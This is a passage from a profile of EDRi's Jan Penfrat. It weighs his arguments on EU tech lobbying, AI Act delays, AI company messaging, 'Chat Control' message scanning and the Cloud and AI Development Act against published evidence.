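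His interviewer asked whether anyone could measure excessive influence over society the way regulators measure a monopolist's profit margins. Penfrat said this was "really hard", and that the difficulty helps explain why competition law failed to restrain these companies. He said technology markets move very fast, and companies can use a security update to put new products, such as AI on phones, on people's devices without anyone choosing to buy them. Competition authorities have also traditionally asked whether a monopoly makes people pay more than they otherwise would. That question doesn't help when the product is free, like Gmail or a web browser, even if it harms society in other ways.

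The campaign group Privacy International makes a similar case in *Interoperability, Privacy, and the Limits of the Digital Markets Act*. It argues that tools built around price and output work poorly against companies that keep people's data inside one ecosystem, and that weak competition lets platforms get away with tracking. A monopoly can therefore harm people through more tracking even when its service is free.

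Authorities can examine more than price, however. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over how it promoted its free search engine and browser on Android phones. Google still dominates search, which supports Penfrat's view that the older tools were too weak, but they did apply to free services.

### Does lobbying money decide the outcome?

Penfrat said Microsoft's Brussels office fills three floors and has about a dozen lobbyists, and that the other large companies have at least as many. Each also belongs to half a dozen industry associations and helps fund think tanks. He also counts some spending that is not technically lobbying, such as Google's support for journalism and Microsoft's support for research into the benefits of AI, because it influences public debate.

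Published figures support his claim that the companies far outspend groups like EDRi. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That is an average of €7 million each, about three times EDRi's entire spending that year and ten times what it spent on advocacy. EDRi's members and consumer groups also lobby, so the overall gap is smaller than this comparison suggests. On an average working day in the first half of 2025, the companies met senior Commission staff more than once and members of the European Parliament twice.

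Penfrat went further when he said that with virtually unlimited money for lobbying "there is very little you cannot do". The history of the DSA and the DMA suggests otherwise, since Parliament and the Council adopted both laws despite the companies' lobbying. SOMO says that lobbying did win several concessions, including the removal of the full ban on surveillance advertising and of the power to break companies up for violating the DMA.

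Several organisations that take the companies' money deny that it determines what they say. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank supported by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, told SOMO that the suggestion was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and that it had itself criticised large technology companies. ACT | The App Association, which says it represents small technology firms but gets most of its money from Apple, said its sponsors have no authority over its positions. The consultancy Oxera, which wrote two reports on the DMA for Amazon, said the conclusions were its own.

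ITIF is right that a funder's interests do not prove an argument wrong. If they did, EDRi's views on Google would be suspect too, because Mozilla and DuckDuckGo help fund it. SOMO answers that each group may sincerely believe its own analysis, but that companies choose to fund groups whose analysis generally supports them. Politicians then hear the same position from many apparently separate groups.

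In SOMO's most damaging example, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of Parliament voting recommendations during the DMA negotiations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the group, and Google funded its EU work. The group told SOMO that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website, but that does not explain why most of the businesses did not remember signing.

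### AI rules and AI companies

A colleague handles AI policy at EDRi, but Penfrat often comments on it under his own name. In a November 2025 post about the Digital Omnibus, he contrasted the Commission's 2020 case for regulating high-risk AI systems with its new plan to delay those rules. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, policing and access to essential services.

The Commission said the package would simplify the law and make Europe more competitive. Its specific reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Penfrat's comparison shows that the Commission's priorities had changed, but not that it had abandoned its earlier case for the rules, since it could still believe in them while thinking they were unworkable without standards. Either way, people assessed by these systems would wait longer for protection.

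SOMO attributes the planned delay to lobbying. It cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which named the AI Act as an example of over-regulation. Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but consulted only one consumer organisation. SOMO also notes that in 2018, 37 of the 56 experts on the Commission's advisory group on AI represented the technology industry. This is good evidence that companies had privileged access, but it does not establish that they caused the delay.

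Penfrat's posts in 2026 are mostly about how AI companies present themselves. On 12 September, Penfrat (2026) mocked them for insisting that everyone should use their models for everything, "right now", while warning that the Houthis in Yemen had used the models to build missile guidance software and that Russia had used them to write code for attack drones.

Three days later Penfrat parodied a company's warning about its most advanced models, replacing the models with steam locomotives. In his version, one locomotive had gone so fast that passengers threw up, which the company called a key moment to reflect on the risks. The company promised that with more coal and bigger boilers, its locomotives would soon fly into space and gain consciousness.

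The joke's point is that a machine that gets faster will not necessarily turn into something else. It applies poorly to general-purpose AI, because developers have given successive models a wider range of abilities, while a locomotive only ever pulls trains. The weapons claims do not depend on machines being conscious, and if they are true, they are a reason for stricter controls. Penfrat's accusation that the companies are inconsistent is more convincing than his dismissal of their warnings as hype.

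On 17 September Penfrat asked reporters to stop calling AI companies' employees "researchers". He argued that no journalist would quote an employee of the tobacco company Philip Morris so uncritically on the effects of smoking. Readers do need to know who pays for a study, but Penfrat also made a much stronger accusation, that these employees publish "whatever their boss tells them to", and offered no evidence for it.

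In October, Penfrat wrote that he very rarely plays around with AI, which he said would surprise nobody who knows him. He had made an exception that evening after wondering who was sitting next to Angela Merkel at an award ceremony.

### Scanning private messages

Penfrat also opposes using AI to scan everyone's private messages for child sexual abuse material, a practice some politicians want to make compulsory. Critics call the idea "Chat Control". He told Vivaldi that it would put all of us "under constant surveillance and suspicion" in case someone did something wrong.

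He argued that technology has removed a practical limit on surveillance. Reading people's letters meant intercepting each one, opening it and resealing it without their noticing. That was too cumbersome on a large scale, although East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, tried. Scanning digital messages takes far less work, so a government no longer has to choose whom to watch. Penfrat also doubted that scanning would do much to protect people, but cited no evidence in the interview.

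The Stasi comparison does not answer the child-protection arguments for scanning. Abusers share images and approach victims in private conversations, where outsiders are unlikely to notice, and a child may be unable to ask for help. An automatic report can lead police to a victim they would not otherwise have found. Finding old images also matters because their continued circulation prolongs the harm to the people in them.

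It is harder to say whether they justify searching everyone. Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at that scale. If software wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless messages, scanning a billion of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. Matching copies of known images causes fewer errors than using AI to assess new images or conversations, but it cannot find abuse that nobody has recorded before.

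*Chat Control 1.0* (Bourdillon, 2026) explains that a 2021 exemption from the EU's ePrivacy Directive already lets platforms scan private messages on their own initiative. The exemption doesn't cover services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. In July 2026, Parliament voted to extend the exemption.

A separate, longer-term law is still going through the EU institutions. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that national governments' representatives were due to vote on their negotiating position on 2 December. He also reported that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Penfrat said in 2025 that EDRi's resistance was having some success but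 that the fight was not yet won.

### Sovereignty for people or for nations

Penfrat wants Europe to depend less on American technology companies because of their concentrated power, not because they are American. He told Vivaldi that some policymakers hear criticism of Big Tech and conclude that Europe needs its own Google or TikTok, but that a European company could abuse such power too. He therefore argues that digital sovereignty should mean "the sovereignty of people and not the sovereignty of nations".

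He wants more public funding for alternatives, more free software and more open standards, which allow products from different suppliers to work together. On 1 October 2026 Penfrat welcomed the Commission's introduction of Element, a chat application built on the open standard Matrix, for 33,000 officials. He was delighted by an official who, according to Politico, had defended the new system because Microsoft offers only a guarantee that it "will not peek inside" Teams. But the Commission is keeping Teams as its default, with Element as a backup.

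His distinction between the sovereignty of people and that of nations is useful, but the two overlap. A foreign government can press a company to hand over data or cut off a service, and users suffer because of where the company is based. Penfrat himself worried that Washington would use its power to protect X from a European fine.

The Commission's main answer to such dependence is the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), proposed on 3 June 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal responds to a growing gap in data centre capacity and would make it simpler to build data centres across the EU while ensuring that they are sustainable. *The EU's proposed CADA*, by Karniyevich and Fazlioglu, describes how governments would create special zones with faster permits.

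The other main part concerns what public bodies buy. Member states would have to assess the sovereignty risks of cloud services for critical public functions, using four levels of sensitivity, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Providers could then show which level they meet. The Commission said it wanted Europe's most critical and sensitive data stored in Europe.

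On 17 October Penfrat announced a first commentary on the proposal, written with Chloé Berthélémy and published by EDRi. He said CADA "represents everything that's wrong with Europe's current approach" to digital sovereignty. By the standard he had given Vivaldi, rating services by their independence from foreign control misses the main problem, because a provider free of foreign influence can still give its users no say.

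Technology companies object for the opposite reason: they think CADA goes too far in favouring European suppliers. CCIA, the lobby group that had sided with EDRi against network fees, called the proposal discriminatory on the day it appeared (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). In October it promoted a study that estimated the hidden cost at €115 billion, six times the Commission's figure (Peters, 2026, *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*). CCIA's members include Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services and could lose public contracts.

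CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, also objected to CADA, warning that most independent providers could not meet its conditions and that Europe would become more dependent on American technology (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). The Commission replied that sovereignty does not depend on a provider's nationality. That reply also weakens the charge of discrimination, although rules that never mention nationality can still be harder for foreign companies to meet.

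In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso concluded that CADA would probably preserve the status quo. They argued that it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security, and so does little to help public buyers build an open source European alternative. This seems to contradict CCIA, but both could be right if the strictest levels shut out foreign companies and apply to very few contracts.

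In the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), researchers at Irion's institute also expressed concern about the rapid expansion of data centres. They said the EU proposal paid too little attention to sustainability and the effects on society.

These critics still have time to influence the text, because Ireland, which has chaired the Council's meetings since July, planned only a progress report by the end of 2026.

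### Where he speaks

Penfrat makes these arguments at conferences, in interviews and in articles for outlets such as euronews, EUobserver and Verfassungsblog. He has speaker profiles at re:publica in Berlin and at the European Internet Forum, which brings members of the European Parliament together with technology companies.

His most informal comments appear on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. His server, eupolicy.social, is for "the EU bubble", the people who work in and around the EU institutions. In August 2026 Penfrat wrote there about helping friends, colleagues and family to give up Big Tech services. He compared this to Morpheus freeing people one at a time in the film *The Matrix*. He admitted that anyone can free only a tiny number of people, but wrote that the right people are "enough for a revolution".

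EDRi made a similar move and had stopped posting on X by the time of the Vivaldi interview, after debating the decision for at least two years. It left more than 35,000 followers behind, which Penfrat said "hurts". He still saw no excuse for anyone to keep contributing to X, because an open social web cannot depend on a centralised commercial platform. He rejected the argument that campaigners must go where their audiences are, saying that people who make it misunderstand who remains on X. He gave no figures for the audience remaining on X or for how many followers EDRi had regained elsewhere.

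In November 2026 he also took on a role outside EDRi, on the board of the Belgian group BeLibre. In its announcement on the 27th, BeLibre (2026) said it hoped he would help it become an authority on privacy, security and digital sovereignty.
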